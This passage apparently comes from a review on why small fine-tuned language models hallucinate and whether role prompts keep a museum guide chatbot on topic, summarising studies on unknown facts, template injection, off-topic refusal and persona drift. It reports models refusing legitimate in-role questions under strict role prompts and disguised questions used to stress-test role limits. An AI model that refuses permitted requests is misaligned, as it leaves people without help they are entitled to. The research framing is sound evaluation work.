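Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first worked out which facts a model already had. They used the base version of PaLM 2-S, a proprietary Google model, and simple questions generated from the database Wikidata, such as where a town is. They asked the model each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers drawn partly at random, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four groups.

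| Group | Most probable answer | Random draws | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right with every prompt | Not needed | 24% |
| Maybe known | Right with some prompts | Not needed | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

Next, they fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,142 examples each, varying the share of unknown facts. Each copy trained on its examples 50 times, by which point it could reproduce all of them. The test questions were about different people and places, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

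The model learned the known examples much faster than the unknown ones. Its test score peaked after five to ten passes, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to then the unknown examples did no harm, and removing them barely changed the score. The score fell as training continued and the model learned them too. A simple equation fits the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

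where K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the total number of examples. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of that half should cost 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. Accuracy with such a training set did fall by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% at the end.

The model also got worse on facts it had known well. When every training example was unknown, accuracy on highly known test questions dropped from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% at the end. Accuracy also fell on seven types of question that the training examples did not include, such as who founded a company or wrote a book. In the equation, learning unknown examples lowered accuracy on these questions by 3.0 points, compared with 8.3 points on the types included in training.

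Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on questions with short answers, and retrained all its parameters. A museum would probably use LoRA, which, according to a 2024 study they cite, preserves more of a model's ability outside the subject of the fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues also counted any failure on a question the model could once answer as a hallucination. Such a failure could mean that the model still stored the fact but invented another answer, or that training had erased the fact.

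### Where answers to unfamiliar questions come from

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied what Llama 2 7B, a small open model, does after fine-tuning when it doesn't know the answer. To measure how familiar a trivia question was, they drew 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counted the wrong ones.

Their explanation starts from what training minimizes. Fine-tuning penalizes a model according to how improbable it made the answer in each example. If the model can't link a question to its answer, it can still reduce the penalty by learning which answers are common among the examples it can't work out. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess". In symbols, it is the distribution P that minimizes

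Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples,

where sᵢ is the answer in example i and L is the penalty. The blind guess does not depend on the question. In ordinary fine-tuning, it simply matches how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples.

They tested this on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, A to D. They made two training sets. In both, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In one set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly. In the other, half were B and half were C. For that second set, a model with no information about the unfamiliar questions gets the lowest average penalty on them by giving B and C a probability of one half each. That penalty is ln 2, or 0.69, compared with ln 4, or 1.39, for spreading the probability evenly over all four letters.

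The fine-tuned models behaved as predicted. Both favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, one model's answers approached an even spread over the four letters, while the other's approached an even split between B and C.

A version with trivia questions is closer to the museum's problem. When every training example had its true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar examples were labeled "I don't know" instead, the model gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. Kang and colleagues also trained a model with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen examples. It said "I don't know" about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the placement of the labels mattered as well as their number.

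The training examples that led to the wrong answers were all true. A true fact that the model has no basis for predicting is as arbitrary to it as a made-up one, so the guide can still learn to invent even if a curator checks every training example against the archive.

The same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn higher scores rather than to copy answers. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four options averages −1.75 points (0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3). The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, and increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0.

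These experiments show that the fine-tuning examples largely determine what a model does when it lacks an answer. Kang and colleagues compared different ways of fine-tuning, so the experiments don't show that a fine-tuned model invents more than it did before. They also deliberately gave the test questions the same form as the training examples, so the results apply to rare subjects but not directly to tasks unlike the examples, such as comparing H4 with a pendulum clock.

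### Inventing or forgetting

Later work has questioned whether the model picks up a general habit of answering without knowledge. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes much of the hallucination to forgetting. After a model learned that "Bergadena", an invented place with a city-like name, is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. It did not make these mistakes when the new places were named with codes such as "Loc_fcfb42", even after learning many new facts.

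If fine-tuning taught a general habit of answering without knowledge, that habit should have appeared with the coded names too. The result fits better with interference, in which storing facts about new cities disturbs what the model had stored about similar ones. If interference is the main problem, teaching the guide about fifty local boatbuilders would mostly harm its answers about other boatbuilders, whereas a general habit would also harm its answers on unrelated subjects such as football.

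The results from Gekhman and colleagues are inconclusive. The harm was smaller for new types of question, as expected if interference were the cause. But the benefit of learning known examples also shrank on those questions, from 7.3 points to 3.2, so fine-tuning may have had less influence on them overall.

Other findings suggest that a model can still have the right fact but not use it. *PRISM* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ghosal and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can make a model neglect the specific subject of a question. The model then gives a generic, plausible answer, close to a blind guess, even if it has stored the right one. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), another group found that newly learned answers become more probable even where they are irrelevant. In the museum example, the model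 might start to credit Samuel Pratt with the sea watches.

In 2024, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers written either by a pretrained model alone or by one that could consult retrieved texts. The fine-tuned model was less factual when it learned from the answers written with retrieved texts. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that this was because those answers contained facts the model lacked. In response to these findings, Meta's developers matched Llama 3's fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

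### Stock figures in financial summaries

A model can also invent things when it is given the source text. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, September 2026) reports a case with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small model from 2023. Li and Liu fine-tuned one version on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, including summaries, then trained that version further on 500 questions about finance and 2,000 calculation exercises. Both times they used LoRA on a 4-bit copy of the model and went through the examples once.

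Each version summarized 240 texts, 160 synthetic and 80 from real company filings. Half of the texts contained amounts, such as a revenue figure, and half contained none. Li and Liu searched the summaries for three levels of invention, from easiest to hardest to detect. Overt inventions are amounts with a currency, like "USD 1.3 billion". Covert-explicit inventions are quantities without a currency, like "3.3 billion". Covert-implicit inventions are claims about a trend or state without a number, like "maintained stable debt levels". The table shows the share of the 240 summaries that their software flagged at each level.

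| | Original model | Financial writing | Financial writing, questions and calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Covert-explicit | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Covert-implicit | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

Some of the paper's percentages do not match its counts. It reports 5.4% for the original model at the overt level, but 15 flagged summaries out of 240 is 6.3%. Its abstract gives 98% for the model with the most training, but its table gives 90.8%, which matches the count of 218 summaries.

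Most of the original model's flags seem to be false alarms. Fourteen of its 15 overt flags came from company filings that contained amounts. Li and Liu report that the model had copied these amounts correctly but the currency format triggered the software. At the covert-implicit level, the software flagged 33 of the original model's 80 summaries of synthetic texts without amounts, mostly because they repeated phrases such as "remained stable" from the source. These flags are why the original model looks worst on the bottom row. When two people checked a sample of summaries, they found that the software had missed nearly half of the covert inventions of both kinds that they agreed on.

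The overt row is much more reliable, and its false alarms make the contrast look smaller than it was. The cleanest comparison uses only the 120 texts that mention no amounts of money, since any amount in their summaries must come from somewhere else. The software flagged 0.8% of these summaries from the original model, 96.7% after training on financial writing, and 90.0% after the additional training.

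The invented figures were often the same. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the summaries from the model trained on financial writing, and "USD 3.3 billion" in 37%. One source text included 142% growth in Nvidia's data-centre revenue but no amounts. The model's summary gave revenue of 1.3 billion dollars, growth of 13%, a specific cash flow and a decline in operating income. Li and Liu call this "template injection". It looks very much like a blind guess, because the output reflects the typical content of a financial summary more than the source text.

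It also happened quickly, since a thousand examples in batches of 16 amount to only about 63 weight updates. Gekhman and colleagues saw no harm from training on unknown facts until after several hundred updates. The two studies used different models and training settings, so these numbers are only roughly comparable, but a model can apparently learn the format of an answer long before it learns many new facts. Stopping training early may therefore protect the guide's existing knowledge without preventing it from filling in a template.

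Li and Liu did not establish which training examples taught the model its stock figures. If many of the example summaries contained amounts missing from their source texts, the model learned from them to add unsupported amounts. The result would be more worrying if the summaries were faithful to their sources, because cleaning the examples would not prevent it.

There is evidence that poor arithmetic wasn't the cause. A version of the model trained only on calculation came within 1% of the right answer on 32% of 50 financial problems, while the original model never did. Yet adding calculation and questions to the training on financial writing raised the rate of overt invention from 82.5% to 90.8%.

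Li and Liu tested whether more training alone caused this increase by training another version on only 3,500 examples of financial writing. Its rate was 64.6%, which they took as proof that the kind of example mattered and the number didn't. But on synthetic texts this version repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit, which left little room for invented figures. Li and Liu acknowledge that this lowered its rate, but they still treat the 26-point gap between it and the model with the most training as unaffected, even though the gap would be too large if 64.6% is too low. The jump from near zero to 82.5% is well supported, but the effect of the calculation exercises is much less certain.

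### Fine-tuning on a small set of examples for one job

A museum or shop is likely to have only a few hundred or a thousand training examples. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (June 2026), Porwal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a chat model from 2023, on a set of about this size. It contained 1,260 questions and answers on the documentation of a software library called Lamini.

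GPT-4 judged about 80% of the model's answers to the test questions correct. But the test questions closely resembled the training questions, so copying the answer to the most similar training question would often have been enough. The model's answers averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the reference answers, and almost half of its correct answers included unnecessary detail.

The researchers then tested whether the model had learned 39 function and parameter names that were probably new to it. The purpose was clear from 23 of the names, such as "add_data", and less obvious from the other 16, such as "test_cache". The model first had to describe each function, then name it from a description, then pick it out of a list of similar names. Only functions that passed one test went on to the next.

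| Test passed | Self-explanatory names | Uncommon names |
|---|---|---|
| All names at the start | 23 | 16 |
| Described the function | 20 | 3 |
| Named it from a description | 9 | 0 |
| Picked it from similar names | 1 | Not tested |

The model's score of 0% for naming functions with uncommon names therefore means none out of three. Three is too few to estimate a rate, but the drop from 16 to 3 in the first test shows that the model could describe a function when the name revealed its purpose and usually failed otherwise. It had learned the style of the documentation but little of its content.

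The errors were also fluent. When the researchers asked whether Lamini could handle audio and video, the model answered that it could and that Lamini's engine could train on both. According to the reference answer, video might need other software. But the researchers didn't run the same tests on Llama 2 before fine-tuning, and it may have invented functions just as readily. The results therefore show how little the model learned from fine-tuning, but they don't show that fine-tuning made it hallucinate more.

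Andreasen and Esterle also lacked this comparison in their study of game merchants. They trained a model on 10 to 20 handwritten exchanges and used it to generate more. After reviewing the output by hand, they had about 115 pairs. They trained another model on these to produce a set of about 564. For the two smallest models, the table shows the share of 100 answers that the judge model passed.

| Model | About 115 pairs | About 564 pairs |
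|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | 55% | 39% |
| DistilGPT-2 (about 82 million) | 16% | 9% |

The Mistral 7B version that scored 93% had also trained on the smaller set. Andreasen and Esterle recommend small, carefully chosen training sets. The experiment can't isolate the effect of training-set size or model size, so it doesn't show whether more examples teach a model to invent more or whether larger models are less prone to it.

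A model trained on the smaller set wrote the larger one and may have filled it with its own mistakes and repetitions, so the sets differed in more than size. Andreasen and Esterle suspect lower quality or overfitting. To isolate the effect of size, they could have drawn random samples of 115 and 300 pairs from the same set of 564. Chance also matters, because with 100 answers each, the gap is 16 points, give or take 14, for TinyLlama and 7 points, give or take 9, for DistilGPT-2.

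The three models also came from different developers and had different training data, and only DistilGPT-2 had no training for conversation. A fair test of size would use several sizes from one model family. Even then, a single merchant could be an unusually easy or hard role, and a score that combines facts with refusals can't show which of them got worse. Without scores for the untuned models, it is unclear whether fine-tuning helped or hurt.

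### Training conversations that ignore their sources

Sometimes the training examples teach a model to invent. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022), Dziri, Milton and colleagues examined Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, three popular collections of conversations in which paid crowdworkers chatted about a subject with a passage of text to draw on. Two linguists checked about 200 replies from each collection and found that 62% to 67% contained something the passage didn't support. Crowdworkers who judged a further 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia found unsupported content in 74% of them.

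Dziri and colleagues counted anything the passage didn't support, including true statements, opinions and personal experiences, so the result doesn't mean that most of the replies were false. Personal disclosures made up more than half of the unsupported content. A person who said they loved a band wasn't saying anything false. But a model has no favourite band, and if it learns to chat from such replies, it also learns that it may ignore the passage.

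The models they trained on these conversations usually invented more than the people had. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 62% of the human replies were at least partly unsupported, compared with 81% of GPT-2's. Replies with no support rose even more, from 20% to 66%. For one model, CTRL, the share of replies that were at least partly unsupported was only 36%, because its developers had trained it to stick to the passage. However, 42% of its replies were supported but uncooperative, and most of these copied large parts of the passage without responding to the conversation. All of these models are obsolete, but the problem with the data doesn't depend on their age.

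Role-playing data may be especially likely to teach a model to invent, because a character needs opinions and memories that no source contains. In *Character-LLM*, the model that wrote the training scenes added details that were missing from the characters' biographies. Anyone who fine-tunes a model to act as a guide using chatty answers should check whether the catalogue supports those answers, not just whether they are true.

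### When fine-tuning lowers hallucination

Fine-tuning can also make a small model more accurate. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) compared Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5 with versions trained further on medicine. The medical versions generally did better at classifying medical texts and answering multiple-choice questions, which is evidence that specialising a model doesn't always make it less reliable. But multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates, because the model must choose one of the options. The test can't show whether it would make up a drug interaction when it could have said it didn't know.

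*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from two recent small models, Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. The researchers compared several ways of limiting the answers in the training examples to information the model had already learned. In the most successful one, Recall Rewrite, they kept a claim in a training answer only if the base model could recall it consistently. The resulting models made fewer false statements in biographies and on another test of factual writing, got better at refusing questions they couldn't answer, and largely kept their general abilities.

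Becker and colleagues conclude that training a model on answers with claims beyond its knowledge causes it to hallucinate. The results support this, though removing those claims seems to reduce hallucination relative to other kinds of fine-tuning, not relative to a model without any. Removing them also probably makes the training answers shorter and more cautious, which could lower the number of errors by itself.

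Other researchers keep the examples the same but change how the model learns from them. Ordinary fine-tuning treats each word of an example as the only right one. *PRISM* describes a 2025 method that gives some of the credit to alternatives, so that the model learns to be less certain. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reports two further remedies. If the model needs to learn only a task, freezing some groups of parameters preserves its performance on the task and reduces hallucination, but prevents it from learning new facts. If it also needs the new facts, keeping its output close to what it was before fine-tuning helps it retain the facts it already knew.

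These successful methods either avoid teaching the model to state facts it can't recall or protect what it already knows while it learns new ones. The harmful experiments did neither. Gekhman and colleagues kept training until the model had memorized every unknown fact, and Li and Liu gave their model no examples of when to leave a number out. How training handles unknown facts seems to matter more than whether a model was fine-tuned at all.

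The museum could therefore sort its own examples before training. Kang and colleagues drew 12 answers to each question from the base model. Doing the same for the museum's thousand questions would take 12,000 short answers, which one computer could produce in a night or two. Examples that the model never gets right, such as who carved the figurehead, could go into the catalogue that retrieval searches. But keeping only the examples that the model always gets right could lower accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues got 40.5% accuracy from training on highly known facts alone, and 43.6% from training on facts that the model sometimes got right.

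## The view that a role prompt does not keep the model within its role

Some visitors will ask the guide questions outside its role, such as what the capital of Australia is, however carefully the museum sorts its training examples. According to the third view, the guide will often answer anyway, sometimes falsely, because a role prompt changes a model's tone more reliably than it limits what the model will talk about.

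The view is plausible because a limit on which questions to answer is harder to follow than a tone. A polite or nautical tone applies to every reply in the same way. To respect a limit, the model has to judge whether each question falls inside it and decline those that don't, even when it could easily answer them and its training has mostly rewarded answering.

If the guide declines a share R of the questions outside its role, and a share e of the answers it does give are false, then

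false answers per outside question = (1 − R) × e.

If a role prompt worked perfectly, R would be 1 and the result would be zero, however little the model knew. Researchers have measured R for many small models but have paid much less attention to e.

### Twenty-one assistants and 3,351 questions outside their jobs

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 open-weight models kept to 21 roles, including a bank assistant, a hotel-booking assistant and a companion for medical patients. The role prompts were thorough. The bank assistant's prompt describes the job, lists permitted and forbidden behaviour, tells the model to resist attempts to change its rules, and includes a sentence for declining other questions and four worked examples.

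Each assistant received 50 questions within its role in English, 50 in Chinese and 50 in Hindi. GPT-5 wrote these questions, and three people had to agree that each one belonged to the role. The questions outside the role were 3,351 short factual multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam collection, on subjects from astronomy to accounting. The researchers also used disguised versions of these, which ask for the same fact but resemble a request within the role.

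A small language model screened the outside questions, but it checked each against only one randomly chosen role. Some nutrition questions may therefore have counted as outside the role of a health assistant that could reasonably answer them. Such cases are probably rare, since several models refused more than 98% of the undisguised questions.

The acceptance rate, A, is the percentage of in-role questions that a model answers. The refusal rate, R, is the percentage of outside questions that it refuses, averaged over the plain and disguised sets. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

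score = 2AR / (A + R).

Llama 3.1 8B accepted 99.52% of the in-role questions in English. It refused 25.47% of the plain outside questions and 1.62% of the disguised ones, so R is 13.545. Its score is

2 × 99.52 × 13.545 / (99.52 + 13.545) = 23.84.

Its score would have been 56.5 with an ordinary average. A model that answered everything would score 50 with an ordinary average but zero with the harmonic mean.

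Few museum visitors would disguise a question, so the refusal rate on plain questions is a better guide to everyday use than the score. Llama 3.1 8B answered three out of four plain questions outside its role, despite about a page of instructions.

All the figures here are for English, because some of the published Chinese and Hindi scores don't match the formula. For example, Gemma 3 12B's rates in Chinese give a score of 38.9, but the paper reports 13.90.

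### Size and step-by-step reasoning

The benchmark covered several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, which can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. The table shows the small sizes. Acceptance rates and scores are for direct answers.

| Qwen3 parameters | Accepted in role | Refused plain outside questions | Refused with reasoning on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 95.90% | 98.64% | 60.54% | 71.89 |
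| 8 billion | 87.52% | 98.96% | 47.69% | 79.28 |
| 4 billion | 98.48% | 59.57% | 92.14% | 50.92 |
| 1.7 billion | 81.62% | 18.53% | 2.98% | 17.40 |
| 0.6 billion | 73.83% | 36.69% | 9.94% | 30.78 |

The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models refused nearly every plain question outside their role when they answered directly. A role prompt can therefore limit which subjects a small model will answer questions about.

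The 1.7-billion-parameter model refused 18.53% of the questions outside its role and 18.38% of those within it, so whether a question fit the role had almost no effect on how often the model refused. The smallest model refused more of the questions outside its role, but it also refused 26% of those within it, so it was only slightly better at distinguishing the two.

The effect of size is less certain than the table suggests, because the 4-billion-parameter model is from a later release than the others. Size also explains little of the difference between families, since Qwen3-8B refused almost four times as many plain outside questions as Llama 3.1 8B. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, refused only 7.90% of them.

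Among the models tested both ways, reasoning lowered the average refusal rate on plain questions from 70.1% to 50.10%. The average for direct answers is 73.76% if it includes a model with 235 billion parameters that the researchers did not test with reasoning. Lei and colleagues suggest that writing out its reasoning gives a model more opportunity to justify an answer.

Reasoning improved the refusal rate of two models, from 59.57% to 92.14% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 81.89% to 99.52% for a 30-billion-parameter model. In both cases, the researchers compared two separately trained models, one for direct answers and one for reasoning. The other five models used the same weights for both, and reasoning lowered the refusal rate of all five. The improvements may therefore come from differences in training rather than from reasoning.

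### An off-topic answer may be true

*OffTopicEval* measures off-topic answers, not hallucinations. If the museum's guide were in the test, "Canberra" would lower its score exactly as much as "Sydney".

Phi-4, which the paper lists as having 15 billion parameters, is the only small model for which the researchers also report accuracy. It answered 81.8% of the plain exam questions correctly, and 68.8% of the versions disguised for the bank's helper. It refused 83.74% of plain outside questions. If its accuracy was the same on the ones it answered, then it gave false answers to about

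(1 − 0.8374) × (1 − 0.818) = 0.030,

or 3% of the plain questions. It refused only 27.75% of the disguised questions, and the same calculation gives about 23%. These are rough estimates, because the questions a model answers may be easier or harder than the ones it refuses. Multiple-choice questions also make false answers less common, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

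Even if the role prompt failed completely, hallucinations might not be more common outside the role than within it. Suppose the guide gives false answers to 20% of questions about local boats, but would get only 5% of common general-knowledge questions wrong. If it answers every outside question, its hallucination rate is 5% outside the role and 20% within it. The prompt's failure explains why the outside rate isn't zero. The outside rate is higher only if the model also gets a larger share of outside questions wrong, perhaps because it lacks the facts or has learned to invent them.

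This limits how much the third view can explain by itself. It best explains hallucination on specialist questions outside the role, such as a medical question to the museum's guide, because a small model is likely to get many of them wrong.

### Refusing the proper questions

A role prompt can also make a model refuse questions it should answer. The table shows the other small models that Lei and colleagues tested.

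| Model | Refused in role | Refused plain outside questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (15B) | 4.9% | 83.7% | 70.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 25.1% | 70.1% | 50.5 |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 32.8% | 35.1% | 48.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.7% | 39.4% | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 25.5% | 23.8 |

Phi-4-mini refused about a third of both the proper questions and the plain outside ones. It scored twice as high as Llama 3.1 8B, even though Llama refused outside questions far more often than proper ones. A program that decided whether to refuse each question by coin toss would score about 50, higher than three of these five models. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well a model separates proper questions from outside ones. The gap between the two refusal rates is more informative. It was 79 points for Phi-4, 25 for Llama and 2 for Phi-4-mini.

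Some requests call for both an answer and a refusal. If a visitor asks when Harrison finished H4 and which nearby restaurant is best, the guide should answer the first question and decline the second. A test that records only whether the model refused can't grade such a reply properly. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) introduces a benchmark for requests like this, in which several of an organization's rules apply at once, because earlier tests usually drew each question from a single rule.

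### Longer prompts, reminders and retraining

Lei and colleagues also tested how much each part of a role prompt contributed by splitting the prompts into eight parts and adding them one at a time. With only the opening description, Phi-4 refused 44% of plain outside questions. The refusal rate rose to 54% with four parts, 77% with five, and 87% with six, but was 84% with all eight.

In the published prompts, the first four sections introduce the assistant, describe its job and list permitted and forbidden behaviour. The fifth tells it to stay strictly within its role even if a user presses it to leave the role, and the sixth gives the sentence to use when declining. If the eight parts match these sections, listing the forbidden behaviour helped much less than telling the model what to do when a user steps outside the role. However, the parts always came in the same order, so the later ones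 might not work as well alone. Refusals of proper questions also rose, from 4% with one part to 12% with six.

The researchers then added a reminder after each question. In one version, they told the model to return to its role prompt before deciding whether to answer. In another, they told it to restate the question as briefly as possible and then decide. These are the results for Phi-4.

| | Accepted in role | Refused plain outside questions | Refused disguised questions |
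|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 95.14% | 83.74% | 27.75% |
| Restate the question | 90.76% | 97.90% | 75.10% |
| Return to the role prompt | 84.38% | 98.78% | 80.03% |

Both reminders made Phi-4 refuse many more outside questions. The full instructions also required an explicit yes or no before any answer, so some of the improvement may have come from making the model decide first.

Whether a reminder is worthwhile depends on what people ask. Suppose visitors ask the museum's guide 1,000 questions, of which 950 are within its role and 50 are plain outside questions. Without a reminder, at Phi-4's rates, the guide would answer about eight outside questions and refuse 46 proper ones. If it were told to return to its role prompt, it would answer only about one outside question but refuse 148 proper ones. A bank might accept refusing about 100 more proper questions to prevent seven or eight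 outside answers, most of them probably true, but a museum probably shouldn't.

Results for larger models were just as mixed. A reminder of the role prompt raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by 41 points and reduced its helpfulness only slightly, but the same reminder cut Gemma 3 27B's acceptance of proper questions from 74% to 37%.

Training a model to refuse questions outside its role is another possible remedy, but it backfired when Lei and colleagues tried it. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-4B on 1,000 in-role questions with answers and 1,000 outside questions with a fixed refusal. The model's refusal rate on plain outside questions fell from 60% to 3%, even though half of the training examples were refusals. The model had generated the in-role answers itself without a role prompt, so training may have taught it to answer as if it had none. One failed attempt doesn't rule out the approach,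 and in *Character-LLM* a small number of protective scenes taught characters to feign ignorance on new questions.

### Whether tone holds up better than limits

Another assumption of the third view is that role prompts reliably change tone. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compares how different instructions affect a model's internal processing. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which produces numbers called activations. Usama and Chang ran 100 general questions with and without each of 20 system prompts, then counted the layers in which the activations changed noticeably. They counted a layer as changed if its similarity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was below 0.95.

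Across 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, these were the average shares of layers that changed.

| Type of instruction | Layers changed |
|---|---|
| Adopt a character or profession | 50.3% |
| Use a certain format | 44.5% |
| Keep to a subject area | 26.2% |
| Refuse or moderate certain content | 7.3% |
| Minimal instruction | 4.9% |

This order fits the third view, because instructions about character affected about twice as many layers as instructions about subject matter. Among the character prompts, the Shakespearean actor affected more layers (61%) than the kindergarten teacher (36%), presumably because the actor's style is further from a model's usual one. Averaged over all 20 prompts, the share of layers affected ranged from 4% in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 69% in OLMo 2 7B.

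But a change in activations doesn't show how well a model follows an instruction. Writing like Shakespeare affects every sentence, while declining a question may take only a small internal change. The result for refusal instructions is especially hard to interpret because the questions were general, and a rule against harmful content has no reason to affect the answer to a harmless question. The comparison between character and subject area is more useful, though the subject-area results differed greatly between models. Usama and Chang did not count off-topic answers.

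### Recognizing a role from the answer

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, tested whether a role is recognizable in a model's answers. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B six occupational roles: a mergers lawyer, a professor of corporate law, a general professor, an administrative assistant, an athlete and a cashier. In each role, each model answered 15 questions from the role's own field and 75 from the other roles' fields. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, then received each question and answer with descriptions of all six roles and picked the role the answer sounded most like.

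For Qwen, the judge identified the role in 94.4% of answers within the role's field and 26.4% of answers outside it. Random guessing would give 16.7%. At face value, the judge could barely detect the role in answers outside its field.

The results without a role prompt change this interpretation. The judge could see the question, and a question about a merger suggests a lawyer however the answer sounds. The table compares identification rates with and without a role prompt. Qwen's within-field rate without a role prompt is calculated here from its overall and outside-field rates.

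| | No role prompt | Role prompt | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, within the field | about 71% | 94.4% | 23 |
| Qwen, outside the field | 6.2% | 26.4% | 20 |
| Llama, within the field | 68.9% | 95.6% | 27 |
| Llama, outside the field | 6.9% | 48.0% | 41 |

For Qwen, the role prompt raised identification about as much outside the field as within it. For Llama, the increase was larger outside the field, partly because about a quarter of its answers there named the role outright, with phrases such as "As a corporate M&A lawyer". Most of the drop from 94.4% to 26.4% therefore seems to come from the questions. The increases aren't perfectly comparable, because the rate within the field can't rise much above 94%, but they give little support to the idea that the role prompt stops working outside its field.

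Sampedro Mazon and colleagues argue that a role should show only faintly on unrelated questions, since a cashier explaining a point of company law has few natural ways to sound like a cashier. This is reasonable, but it also limits what the study can add to the third view. The role prompts instructed the models to show occupational habits on every subject, so answering an outside question was correct. The study therefore can't show whether either model would have declined such a question if told to.

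The judge also scored how fully each answer expressed its role, from 0 to 3. Outside the field, 73% of Qwen's answers with a role prompt scored 2, but so did 92% of its answers without one, so a score of 2 is weak evidence of a role. To check the judge, one of the researchers chose the answer that expressed the role better in each of 50 pairs of Qwen's answers, without knowing how each had been produced. The researcher agreed with the judge on 20 of 25 pairs within the field and on 18 of the 24 pairs outside it that had a clear choice. The judge seems about equally reliable in both settings, but the sample is small, and nobody checked its identification of roles or its scores for Llama.

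### The role inside the model

Activations can show whether a role still affects a model when its answers barely reveal it. For each question, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues subtracted the activations under the model's default prompt from those under the role prompt:

difference = activations with the role − activations without it.

Subtraction removes much of the question's own effect. Averaging the differences over many questions gives a "role vector", a list of numbers that represents the effect of the role. For each role, the researchers made one vector from questions within its field and another from questions outside it. They compared their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

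On Qwen, the two vectors for the same role had an average similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.37 for vectors from different roles. On Llama, the averages were 0.77 and 0.55. Matching each outside vector to the closest role gave the correct role every time on Qwen. On Llama, this method usually failed for the cashier at two of the three sampling settings but worked for the other five roles.

So the role still has a consistent effect inside the model on unrelated questions, even when a reader could hardly detect it. This is not very surprising, because the role prompt was still part of the text the model was processing. The effect also doesn't show that the model used the information about its role to decide what to say, or that it recognized a limit and ignored it.

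Researchers can also try to strengthen a role directly by altering the activations of an open-weight model. Adding the role vector while Qwen answered under a role prompt raised overall identification from 37.8% to 49.8%, but made the answers slightly less coherent. Lei and colleagues used a similar method to strengthen limits on subject matter. In the role of the bank's helper, Qwen3-4B's refusals of plain outside questions rose from 50% to 70%, but its acceptance of proper questions fell from 97% to 91%. They tested the method on only two of the 21 roles, and the best settings differed between models.

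### How a role fades during a conversation

If a museum visitor asks ten questions in a row, the role prompt is a small part of the text the model is processing by the tenth. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) similarly found that, over long dialogues, models followed their characters less closely and behaved more as they would with no character.

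Small models also keep to their role less as a conversation goes on. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues ran 18 conversations of 30 turns with each of their models. On the scale from 0 to 3, Qwen's average fell from 2.37 in the first five turns to 2.19 in the last five, and Llama's from 2.44 to 2.11. Answers without a role prompt scored only a little above 2 in the single-question test, so the models may have lost more than half of what the role prompt had added. Adding the role vector to the prompt did not slow the decline in either model.

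Long answers may explain part of Qwen's decline, since 35% of its answers in turns 21 to 30 hit the 512-token limit. The subject of a conversation can also matter. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models without a role prompt stayed close to their usual assistant character when discussing code or writing, but moved well away from it when discussing emotional problems or the nature of AI.

Most of this work measures whether a model stays in character, so it doesn't show whether limits on subject matter fade in the same way. Lei and colleagues provide some evidence that they do. In the role of a human-resources assistant, Phi-4 normally refused 88% of undisguised questions outside its role, but only 59% after it had answered a disguised one earlier in the conversation. It also refused fewer outside questions after a series of questions within its role. The effect varied between models, and Mistral's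 24-billion-parameter model still refused 99% of undisguised outside questions after answering a disguised one.

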